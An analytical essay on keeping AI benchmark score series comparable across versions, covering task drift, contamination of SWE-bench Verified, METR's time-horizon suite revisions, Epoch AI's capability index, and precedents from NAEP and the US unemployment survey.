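Maintainers can't label a change they haven't noticed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, prebuilt software images so that everyone would run the same tasks. But the tasks had internet access, and packages, websites and other outside resources kept changing. Terminal-Bench's maintainers counted nine affected tasks in May 2026, and *Benchmarks as Software* counted 12 in November. Two scores labeled 2.0 could therefore come from tasks that behaved differently.

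*Benchmarks as Software* recommends rerunning each task's reference solution, since a solution that used to pass should still pass. Rerunning was more reliable than having language models inspect the tasks. When cheaper models tried to identify this drift, their agreement was between 0.21 and 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But rerunning catches only changes that break the solution. If a package update made a task easier, the solution would still pass and the change would go unnoticed.

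Cutting off internet access prevents much of this. Epoch AI does so for SWE-bench Verified, mainly to prevent cheating. It leaves out 16 tasks, some of which have tests that need a network connection. MLE-bench had a related problem. Before 18 March 2026, two evaluators who built version 4 on different days may have had different code. On that date, its maintainers specified which copy of the upstream code goes into its software image.

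Even a change that the maintainers know about may not get a new version number. In April 2026, Inspect Evals fixed a bug in MLE-bench that could make runs overwrite each other's configuration files when someone started several at once with different processor settings. The version changed from 6-D to 6-E, so the number stayed the same. That is reasonable for most users, since the bug couldn't affect anyone who ran one evaluation at a time. But some runs under 6-D may have used the wrong hardware, and their scores have the same version number as correct ones.

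A leaderboard can also mix setups in one table. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists some models run with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, and others run with a limit of 250 turns and no cost cap. The five highest-ranked models ran in a different harness from the rest. Grey text and asterisks mark these differences, but no version number separates the scores. GPT-5 scores 23.3% in the accompanying text and 41.8% in the table. The higher turn limit may explain much of the gap, though the reasoning setting could also differ.

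These differences are easily lost when someone quotes the scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a rise on this test from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. The starting figure matches GPT-5's earlier score. Starting from GPT-5's later score of 41.8% would reduce the gain to 38.5 points, so about a third of the apparent progress may come from the changed setup.

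Software can prevent some of these mistakes if every result includes its version. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) report that they revised their harness's results format 13 times in five weeks. They warn that without version labels, analysis scripts would compare incompatible results without raising an error. Inspect's logs record the versions of the test and the software packages, so a script could block any plot that joins results from different versions in one line.

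### A frozen test that goes out of date

SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can lose its value even if nobody changes it. OpenAI released its 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers had screened them for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. One task's tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

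OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the suite, well above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. Faulty tasks matter more as scores approach the maximum (saturation). The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 tasks. If most of the faulty tasks were among them, little was left to distinguish a very good model from a better one.

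The second problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models remembered some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

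OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on the old test then rose much further. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that runs most models in the same plain harness, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% by 1 September 2026. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the solutions, or the maintainers may have corrected some tests in the meantime. It isn't possible to tell which from the score alone. Vals AI has since archived the test because of saturation. The top seven models were within 2 points of each other, a gap that could be due to chance.

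A new version would have fixed the faulty tasks but not the contamination. Maintainers could have removed those tasks, raised the version number and rerun the older models on the new version. Contamination changes the models while the setup stays the same. The scores remain comparable in the sense used here, because the difference between them still comes from the models, but part of that difference may be memory of the answers rather than skill.

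Gilda and Gilda propose an expiry date for every score, after which evaluators would have to measure again. They cite evidence that a public test becomes contaminated within six to twelve months. By that rule, SWE-bench Verified would have expired between February and August 2025, at least six months before OpenAI abandoned it. They haven't tested how long a score should stay valid, and they recognise that teams might rerun a test just to renew the date. Rerunning a contaminated test also wouldn't remove the contamination. An evaluator could instead decide in advance what would end a series, such as several models scoring above 95% or clear signs that models remember the solutions.

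A replacement test may be no better than the old one. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An evaluator who had followed OpenAI's advice in February would by then have had less than five months of scores in the new series.

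## Linking an old series to a new one

An evaluator who moves to a new test can keep using the old scores by running some of the same models on both tests. This is called a parallel run, and the models run on both tests are called anchors. The evaluator uses the anchors' paired scores to derive a rule for converting old scores to the new scale, then applies it to models that were run only on the old test. Statistical agencies do much the same when they redesign a survey. The rule can be as simple as a single number, but applying it always requires assuming that the other models' scores convert the same way as the anchors' scores.

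### Conversion rules and their assumptions

The simplest rule is a constant ratio. If h₁ is a model's time horizon on the old test and h₂ its horizon on the new one,

h₂ = r × h₁

The evaluator estimates r as the geometric mean of h₂/h₁ over the anchors. The rule assumes that the new test multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, apart from noise. If so, the doubling time stays the same, because multiplying every point by a constant moves the trend up or down without tilting it. One anchor is enough to calculate r, but not to check whether the factor is constant.

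A linear transformation allows for tilt as well. Horizons span such a wide range that it makes sense to work with their logarithms:

log h₂ = a + b log h₁

Here b is how much the new test stretches the distances between models. When b is 1, the rule reduces to a constant ratio again. When b is 1.2, the same models appear to progress 1.2 times as fast on the new test. The rule assumes that the stretch is the same at every level, so a value of b estimated from mid-level models also holds for the best ones.

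Both rules start from finished scores. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, starts from the results on individual tasks. In a common form, the probability that model m solves task i is

p = σ(k(C_m − D_i))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_i is the task's difficulty, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder, and σ is the logistic function. The results don't determine where zero lies on this scale or how big a unit is, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they apply such a model to METR's data. Two task suites analysed separately therefore give two scales, and shared tasks can join them:

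D_new = A × D_old + B

The scaling factor A is the ratio of the standard deviations of the shared tasks' difficulties on the two scales, and the constant B makes their averages equal. The same A and B then convert the models' capabilities from one scale to the other. An evaluator can also analyse both suites together and get a single scale directly.

This method assumes that the shared tasks keep their relative difficulty from one setup to the next, and that a single ability explains success on all of them. Its advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to run any model on both tests. If the old records include a retired model's attempts at tasks that are still in the suite, the evaluator can place that model on the new scale without rerunning it.

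### METR's move from 170 tasks to 228

METR's time-horizon model has almost the same form:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The human time t takes the place of difficulty in item response theory, and the horizon h takes the place of capability. However, t comes from people, while item response theory estimates difficulty from the models' own results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the analysis fits h and β for each model independently, so adding a new model never changes an old model's horizon.

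The same fit also gives the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed 80% of the time:

h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a seventh when β is 0.7. A rule for converting 50% horizons from the old suite to the new one will therefore give wrong 80% horizons if β also differs between the suites.

METR still needs a link when it replaces tasks, even though human time is a unit from outside the test, as its January 2026 revision shows. In moving from the old version, TH1, to the new one, TH1.1, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, or 45% of the new suite.

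The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The human times at the top of the scale are therefore now mostly researchers' estimates. METR also changed its harness at the same time, but thinks this explains a relatively small part of the shift in time horizons.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold's tool calls. Others had been far behind the leading models when they came out, so METR thought they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR could include o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 only because it ran them on the new tasks in the old harness before OpenAI withdrew them.

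Leaving out weak models makes sense when estimating a trend among the leaders, but it isn't ideal when choosing anchors. A model is more likely to count as a leader if luck raised its old score, and that luck won't carry over to a rerun. Anchors picked for their high old scores will therefore tend to make the new test look harder than it is.

The effect on the doubling time depends on the period.

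| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the doubling time is about 20% shorter under TH1.1 than under TH1. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year is about 26% higher. Horizons would grow 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. The 95% intervals are 129 to 211 days under TH1 and 107 to 161 days under TH1.1, so each estimate lies inside the other's interval or very near it. As in the harness comparison, these intervals include the uncertainty from drawing a new sample of tasks, so their overlap is weak evidence that the trend is unchanged.

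The stitched trend uses TH1.1 horizons where they exist and TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In effect, METR linked the early end of the series with a constant ratio of 1. That ratio may well be right, because tasks that take people less than a minute largely determine the horizons of such weak models, and both suites have 66 of them. The added tasks all come from HCAST, one of METR's collections of longer tasks.

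Still, the 196 days do not independently confirm the original trend, because the three earliest points are identical in both fits and strongly influence a line that starts in 2019. The other points did move, and METR notes that the stitched trend is slightly less straight than the original.

People can easily lose track of which period a doubling time covers when they report it. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about the revision, calls faster estimated progress the most relevant news in it and gives METR's old doubling time as seven months. That figure covers the whole period since 2019, for which the new estimate is the same. The estimate that changed is for a shorter period, where the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

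### A worked link with seven models

METR's table gives TH1 and TH1.1 horizons for seven models. The last two columns below show the TH1.1 horizons predicted from the TH1 horizons by a constant ratio and by a linear rule, both estimated from these seven models. All figures are in minutes.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Constant ratio | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
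| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 83 | 95 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 90 | 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 133 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 278 | 439 |

The revision changed some results substantially, although the geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96. GPT-4 1106's result fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, but these changes largely offset each other in the mean. Because the weak models' results fell and the strong models' rose, the trend became steeper, and multiplying the old results by a constant ratio cannot reproduce that.

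The linear rule comes much closer. A least-squares fit to the logarithms gives

h₂ = 0.35 × h₁^1.26

A stretch of 1.26 shortens a doubling time of 165 days to 131, the same figure METR found. The match is partly luck, since METR's two trends use somewhat different sets of models. But with only these seven models plotted by release date, the doubling time still falls by about a fifth, from about 174 days with the old horizons to 138 with the new ones, so the difference in sets is not the main reason for the change.

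However, the stretch depends entirely on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, b is 1.03, and a constant ratio of about 1.23 fits the other five models reasonably well. The two GPT-4 versions have an average ratio of 0.52. No anchors fall between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so the data can't show whether the ratio rises steadily or jumps somewhere in that gap.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis may explain GPT-4's large fall. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI models. All four GPT-4 horizons lie in this range, where a small change in how many tasks a model solves can change its horizon a lot. GPT-4 may therefore have performed only slightly worse on the new suite. If so, a link based on task difficulty could show much less stretch than one based on minutes. Nguyen and Fithian analysed only the TH1.1 suite, so this remains to be checked.

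The choice of rule matters for models without a new estimate. Claude Opus 4.1 had a TH1 horizon of 114 minutes, and METR's table has no TH1.1 figure for it. The constant ratio from all seven models gives a TH1.1 estimate of 110 minutes, the linear rule 136, and the ratio from the five recent models 140. The scatter of the anchors implies a 95% prediction interval of roughly 66 to 280 minutes around the linear estimate. This estimate is precise enough to place Opus 4.1 on a chart covering several years, but not to rank it among the models released that summer.

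With this much scatter, the 95% interval for the constant ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. More anchors would narrow it, but slowly. Estimating the ratio to within 10% would take around 85 anchors, more than twice as many models as METR had ever measured under TH1.

### Equating and looser links

Testing specialists reserve the word "equating" for the strict case, where it makes no difference which version of an exam a candidate took. Both versions must measure the same ability with the same precision. The conversion must work equally well in both directions and be the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data. Two sittings of one exam, written to the same plan, can come close to meeting these conditions. A table that converts scores between the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, is a looser link. Universities can use it to compare candidates roughly, even though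 the tests differ in content.

TH1 and TH1.1 are loosely linked. METR chose the new tasks without rigid selection criteria, so the two suites probably measure slightly different things. Precision has also changed, with the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval falling from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. The conversion between the suites clearly depends on the group of models, since the GPT-4 versions give a ratio of 0.52 and the later models give 1.23.

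The direction of the regression matters less here. Predicting old horizons from new ones and then inverting the rule gives a b of 1.28 instead of 1.26. Testing specialists often prefer to set b to the ratio of the two standard deviations because this gives the same value in both directions, in this case 1.27.

A more basic objection is that test scores may only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase on a benchmark could correspond to a huge gain in real ability or to almost none. If benchmark data can show which model is better but not by how much, it can't show how fast AI is progressing. METR's revision partly supports this objection, because all seven models kept their ranks while the distances between them grew by about a quarter.

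The time horizon is a partial answer, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. But the choice of tasks still affects a model's measured horizon. METR considers the mix of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice in the analysis. Replacing part of the task suite shortened the recent doubling time by about a fifth, whereas ErnestScribbler changed it by less than a tenth by treating the human times differently.

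### The longer tasks of November 2026

By 2026, the best models were solving most of the TH1.1 tasks, so METR needed harder ones. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added a new set, TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones and that some are more open-ended. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

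Human time connects the old tasks to the new ones. Because every task has a length in human time, results on a 10-minute task from TH1.1 and a 40-hour task from TH2 can go on the same curve of success against length, even if the two suites share no tasks. Human time must mean the same thing in both suites, so that a 20-hour task in TH2 is about as hard for a model as a 20-hour task in TH1.1 would be. If the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, the newest models' estimated horizons will be too short and progress will appear to slow.

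The human times are also least certain for long tasks. METR warns that the longest time estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, because an error can put a task at the top of the list. Capping every TH1.1 task at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. A similar bias in TH2 would make the newest models look more capable than they are.

Open-ended tasks are harder to link. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. If every model fails a task, we learn that it is hard for current models but not how hard, so it can't help place the new suite relative to the old one. The task could become informative once some models succeed.

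A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 days in January. Progress may have sped up, but the tasks and the period have both changed, and TH1.1 already gave 89 days for models since 2024. The best check would be to run both suites on models whose horizons are between about one and 16 hours, a range both should be able to measure. If those models get similar horizons on each suite, the new points can continue the old line.

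Readers can easily mix up the versions. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original estimate was seven months, while four months is close to the 131 days that TH1.1 gives for models since 2023.

### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no outside unit like human time. It takes scores from dozens of benchmarks and estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, using only the scores themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, puts both on one scale, in the manner of item response theory. The current version, as Epoch AI describes it, expects model m to score

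σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

on benchmark b, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Benchmarks can have the same difficulty and still differ a lot in slope. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Averaging raw scores would ignore this difference and count ten percentage points the same on both.

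Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the index can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose, for example, that two tests both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the first test, and a new model scores 50% on the second. A third model takes both, scoring 80% on the first and 20% on the second. Its capability is 14 points above the difficulty of the first test and 14 points below that of the second, so the second test is 28 points harder. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the new model must be 28 points more capable than the old one.

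The comparison depends on the model that took both tests. If a better scaffold had raised its score on the second test from 20% to 25%, the gap would shrink from 28 points to 25. In the real index, many models connect most benchmarks, so one wrong score has less effect. But if a change of scaffold affects most of the connecting models in the same way, the error won't average out. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, lists infrastructure for like-for-like benchmark scores as future work.

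Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are poor measures of capability. Even with many results, two sets of scores can't be compared directly if too few results connect them. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from the public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Too few results connect the public and internal data for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with the public index, even though the method is the same.

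After fitting, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

These two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If new results narrowed the underlying gap between the anchors by 10%, all other distances on the scale would therefore grow by 11%, even though the other models had not changed. Models far above GPT-5 would move the most.

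Old scores can change each time Epoch AI refits the index with new results, whereas METR's old scores never change when it adds a model. Anyone studying a trend should take all the scores from one release of the index, because combining scores from different releases would bring back the problem the index is meant to solve.

The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this assumption and estimates four abilities per model. It notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, and cites an Epoch AI analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, which it called "Claudiness". If Claude models are unusually good at some benchmarks, the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark will depend on whether Claude models or others are used to link it to the old ones.

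Such errors matter because one use of the index is to detect accelerations in AI progress. The paper's method searches for a single date at which the trend becomes steeper. If a new group of benchmarks is linked incorrectly, the trend could bend at the date they enter the index, and the method might detect a false acceleration.

### Where anchors run out

Companies withdraw old models, so an evaluator who waits until the new test is ready may find that half the candidate anchors are gone. METR's last-minute runs of o1-preview and GPT-4 suggest that an evaluator can do better by running a model on whatever new tasks are ready when its developer announces its retirement. Evaluators can also use old results on tasks that did not change. METR has published its data for both versions, so anyone could use the 102 unchanged tasks to try to place the 19 models without TH1.1 horizons on the new scale.

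Few anchors reach the frontier, where links matter most. Evaluators usually introduce a new test because the old one no longer measures the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a TH1.1 horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a perfect measurement of Opus 4.6 on a harder suite would give a poor link, because its old score is so uncertain. Models a little behind the frontier make better anchors, but the evaluator then has to assume that the same conversion between old and new scores holds for more capable models.

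That assumption can lead to large errors. In the worked example, the linear rule puts Opus 4.5 at 439 minutes, but its actual TH1.1 horizon is 320 minutes. For a model with a TH1 horizon of 12 hours, the linear rule would give about 23 hours, and the ratio from the five recent models would give about 15. There is no way to tell from the seven anchors which estimate is closer.

Later models may also have seen the shared tasks in training. Those models would then pass the tasks more often than their ability warrants, so the link would place them too high on the scale and exaggerate progress. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public. When METR recalculated horizons without the public tasks, most models' results changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

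A leak probably didn't cause the drop, although it looks that way. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of research tasks that mostly involve making something run faster or better. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong at this kind of problem elsewhere. METR suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Whatever the cause, five tasks that can change a leading model's horizon that much should have little weight in linking two suites.

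An evaluator can look for leaked tasks by estimating each shared task's difficulty twice, once from old models' results and once from new models' results. A task that has become much easier relative to the others may have leaked, and the evaluator can recalculate the link without it. This works as long as most of the shared tasks are sound, because if they have all leaked to the same extent, none will stand out.

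### Errors along a chain

A series that runs for years will need several links, and each adds its own error. Because the conversion factors multiply, their relative errors combine roughly like this when they are small and independent:

total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²)

Three links with independent errors of 10% each have a combined error of √300, or about 17%. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about a month of progress.

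The total error can be larger if the errors aren't independent. Suppose every revision removes tasks that models found confusing, and each time the evaluator underestimates by 10% how much this raises scores. The errors are then all in the same direction, and after three links the newest scores are about 33% too high. Repeating each parallel run wouldn't reveal this, because the error comes from the rule for choosing tasks.

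Linking every new version directly to the first avoids a long chain. The same anchors would take the first test and each later one, so no comparison would need more than one link. This works until the tests become too hard for the anchors. A model with a four-minute horizon would fail almost everything in a suite of 20-hour tasks, and its near-zero score would not show how the suites compare. A practical compromise is to use each group of anchors for several versions and overlap the groups, so that the chain has fewer links.

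### Open-weight models as permanent anchors

Models with downloadable weights could solve the problem of retirement, because an evaluator who keeps a copy can rerun it on any future test. The saved copy also stays the same, so tasks that leak later can't raise its score the way they can raise a new model's. None of the seven models in the worked example is open-weight, but METR already has candidates among the open-weight models it has measured, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking.

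Keeping the weights isn't enough, because hosting companies can change how they serve an open-weight model. METR says it has to find a host with stable, correct inference that also agrees not to keep any data, since most of its tasks are private. An anchor meant to last should therefore run on the evaluator's own computers, which also keeps the tasks private, with the inference software and settings saved alongside the weights. This requires hardware and the work of keeping old software running on new machines. The evaluator could check whether a reinstalled copy still behaves as it did by giving it a short set of fixed questions with known answers.

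Even a perfectly preserved model shows only how a new setup affects that model, and harness effects differ between models. For example, an open-weight anchor from 2025 may perform poorly with a tool format that newer closed models use easily. If all the anchors are open-weight and most of the series is closed, the link could be precise but wrong for the models readers care about. Evaluators could test for this while both kinds of model are available by estimating the link once from open-weight anchors and once from closed ones.

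Open-weight anchors also become outdated, so an evaluator would need to add a strong new one every year or so and run it on the current test immediately. Together, the anchors would cover a wide range of ability, including the gap between 8.5 and 56 minutes, where the seven-model link has none.

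## How statistical agencies keep a series consistent

Statistical agencies have been replacing tests and questionnaires for decades while publishing results that readers treat as one series. They too use parallel runs, which they usually call bridge studies or overlap samples. Some of their changes went wrong, and researchers later largely worked out why.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In 1986, its reading scores fell so far that the people who ran it didn't believe them. Scores for 17-year-olds dropped by the equivalent of about two years of growth, only two years after the previous test. Scores fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

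*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's staff also doubted the drop because they had asked test publishers and state officials about other reading tests, and none had shown a similar decline. The staff then looked for a cause in the sampling, the statistics and the types of question. They also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing. None of this explained the drop, and NAEP delayed its report.

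*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It couldn't rule out changes in the test itself, and the existing data couldn't show how much those changes had affected the results. Questions from 1984 had reappeared in different places in the booklets and beside different questions. Students also took the test 22 days earlier and had more questions to answer about their background, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988).

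That article describes the findings of an expert panel under Edward Haertel, who later wrote the 2016 history. The panel noticed that the gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and suggested the changes had hurt weak readers most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. Stricter graduation requirements may have led more students to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed.

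One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that schools had caused it, for example by teaching less phonics. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. The 1984 and 1986 results couldn't show who was right because both the students and the test had changed. Similarly, if both the model and the setup change between two evaluation runs, the results can't show which one caused a difference in scores.

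NAEP made the missing comparison in 1988, when it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students. Because everyone took the test in the same year, a decline in reading couldn't explain a difference between the versions. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results. According to Rothman's summary, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), the most likely cause of the difference was that students had met the old questions in a new context. Reading ability had dipped slightly in 1986 at all three ages and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. The investigators said they didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report.

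Context matters because of how NAEP calculates scores. Suppose 70% of students answer a question correctly when it comes early in the booklet, but only 65% when it comes late, because some are tired or short of time. NAEP's statistical model holds the question's difficulty fixed, so it records the drop as a loss of ability. Drops of a few points on many questions can add up to a large false decline. An AI evaluator takes a similar risk by reusing old tasks in a new harness.

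The investigation led to a rule that testing specialists still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Albert Beaton, who led the technical work, added that nobody can follow it exactly. NAEP's new contract also required extensive field tests of any new design, and Zwick and colleagues recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

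NAEP staff investigated the drop because they couldn't believe that scores had really fallen so far. If the new booklets had lowered scores by only a point or two, NAEP might well have reported the false decline.

### Two national tests side by side

NAEP began running two tests before the anomaly. The Educational Testing Service took over the programme in 1983 and redesigned it. From 1984 in reading and 1986 in mathematics, it tested a large sample under the new design (the main test) and a smaller one under the old procedures, in which a tape recording played the questions aloud and set the pace. Until 1988, NAEP reported results from both on one scale. In the early 1990s, the main test got new content and scales, and the two became separate series.

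| | Long-term trend test | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Ages 9, 13 and 17 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Content | Objectives from 1979–80 (reading) and 1981–82 (mathematics) | Revised several times since 1990 |
| Typical demands | Traditional, fairly basic skills | More complex reasoning and longer written answers |
| Start of the trend | Early 1970s | 1990 (mathematics) and 1992 (reading) |

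Haertel notes that the trends in the two series don't quite match where they overlap. Both could still be accurate. If schools spend less time on pencil-and-paper arithmetic and more on solving problems, scores could fall on the long-term test and rise on the main one. The trends can also differ because age groups and grades contain somewhat different children. An evaluator who publishes a fixed-setup line and a best-setup line should expect similar disagreements.

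The older test still lets researchers compare today's students with those of the 1970s, which a series starting in 1990 can't do. It also picks up recent changes. According to LA School Report, 85% of 13-year-olds scored above 250 in mathematics in 2012, but only 70% did in the most recent test.

NAEP's long-term test has changed more than its reputation suggests. Its objectives changed with each assessment in the 1970s, and only 53 questions connected the 1984 reading results for 17-year-olds to earlier ones. Yet in 2005, the US education secretary described it as the same exact test for over 30 years. NAEP kept the test almost unchanged during the 1990s, but the questions went out of date. It eventually dropped the science version because so much of its content was obsolete.

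In 2004, NAEP replaced old questions, stopped using the tapes and began to offer accommodations to students with disabilities and to English learners. *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* explains that many of the questions dated from the late 1960s. NAEP tested students under both the old and new procedures in 2004. The table gives the reading scores of nine-year-olds.

| | Old procedures | New procedures | Change |
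|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |

Adding 3 points to every new score would have corrected the average, but it would have made the weakest readers look worse than before and the strongest look better. The effect was uneven mainly because NAEP now tested students it would previously have excluded. NAEP therefore ended the old trend line in 2004 and started a new one, plotting both results for that year. Readers can compare earlier scores with the 2004 result from the old procedure, and later scores with the 2004 result from the new one.

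Writing the new questions was also harder than it should have been, because nobody had ever written a full framework for the long-term test and its developers had to infer the objectives from the surviving questions. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if the tasks survive but nobody remembers why the original team chose them. A page or two on what each group of tasks is meant to measure would help whoever has to replace them.

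### A parallel survey with its own bias

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau redesigned the survey in January 1994, introducing new questions and replacing paper forms with laptops. Under the old wording, which dated from 1967, interviewers asked anyone who "appears to be a homemaker" whether they had spent most of the previous week keeping house or doing something else.

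To measure the effect of the redesign, the agencies ran a parallel survey of 12,000 households with the new method from July 1992 to December 1993. They compared its results with those of the main survey, which still used the old method. BLS concluded that the redesign would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, or 0.5 after rounding. It described comparisons from the parallel survey as its best estimate of the redesign's effect.

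When the main survey switched to the new method in January 1994, the agencies moved the parallel households to the old one for five months. If the new method raised measured unemployment by half a point, the parallel survey should have gone from half a point above the main survey to half a point below it, but it stayed above.

Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explained this with two effects. N is the effect of the new method, and P is anything else that made the parallel survey's rate different from the main survey's. The gap between the parallel survey and the main one should then be

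before January 1994: P + N

after January 1994: P − N

Half the difference between the two gaps gives N, the effect of the new method, and half their sum gives P, the effect of the parallel survey. Polivka and Miller fitted this model to 20 months of data and estimated N at 0.079 points and P at 0.41. These figures imply a gap of about 0.49 points before the switch, close to the original estimate, and about 0.33 after it. Most of what BLS had attributed to the new method was therefore an effect of the parallel survey. The standard error of N is 0.076, so the new method may have had no effect on the overall rate, but an effect of half a point is very unlikely.

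Nobody knows for certain why the parallel survey found more unemployment. Its households came from a sample designed for a crime survey, and its staff knew they were part of an experiment. Supervisors also said in focus groups that interviewers on the main survey had larger caseloads and so less time to pursue households that didn't respond at first. Supervisors on the parallel survey had more time to spot and fix problems.

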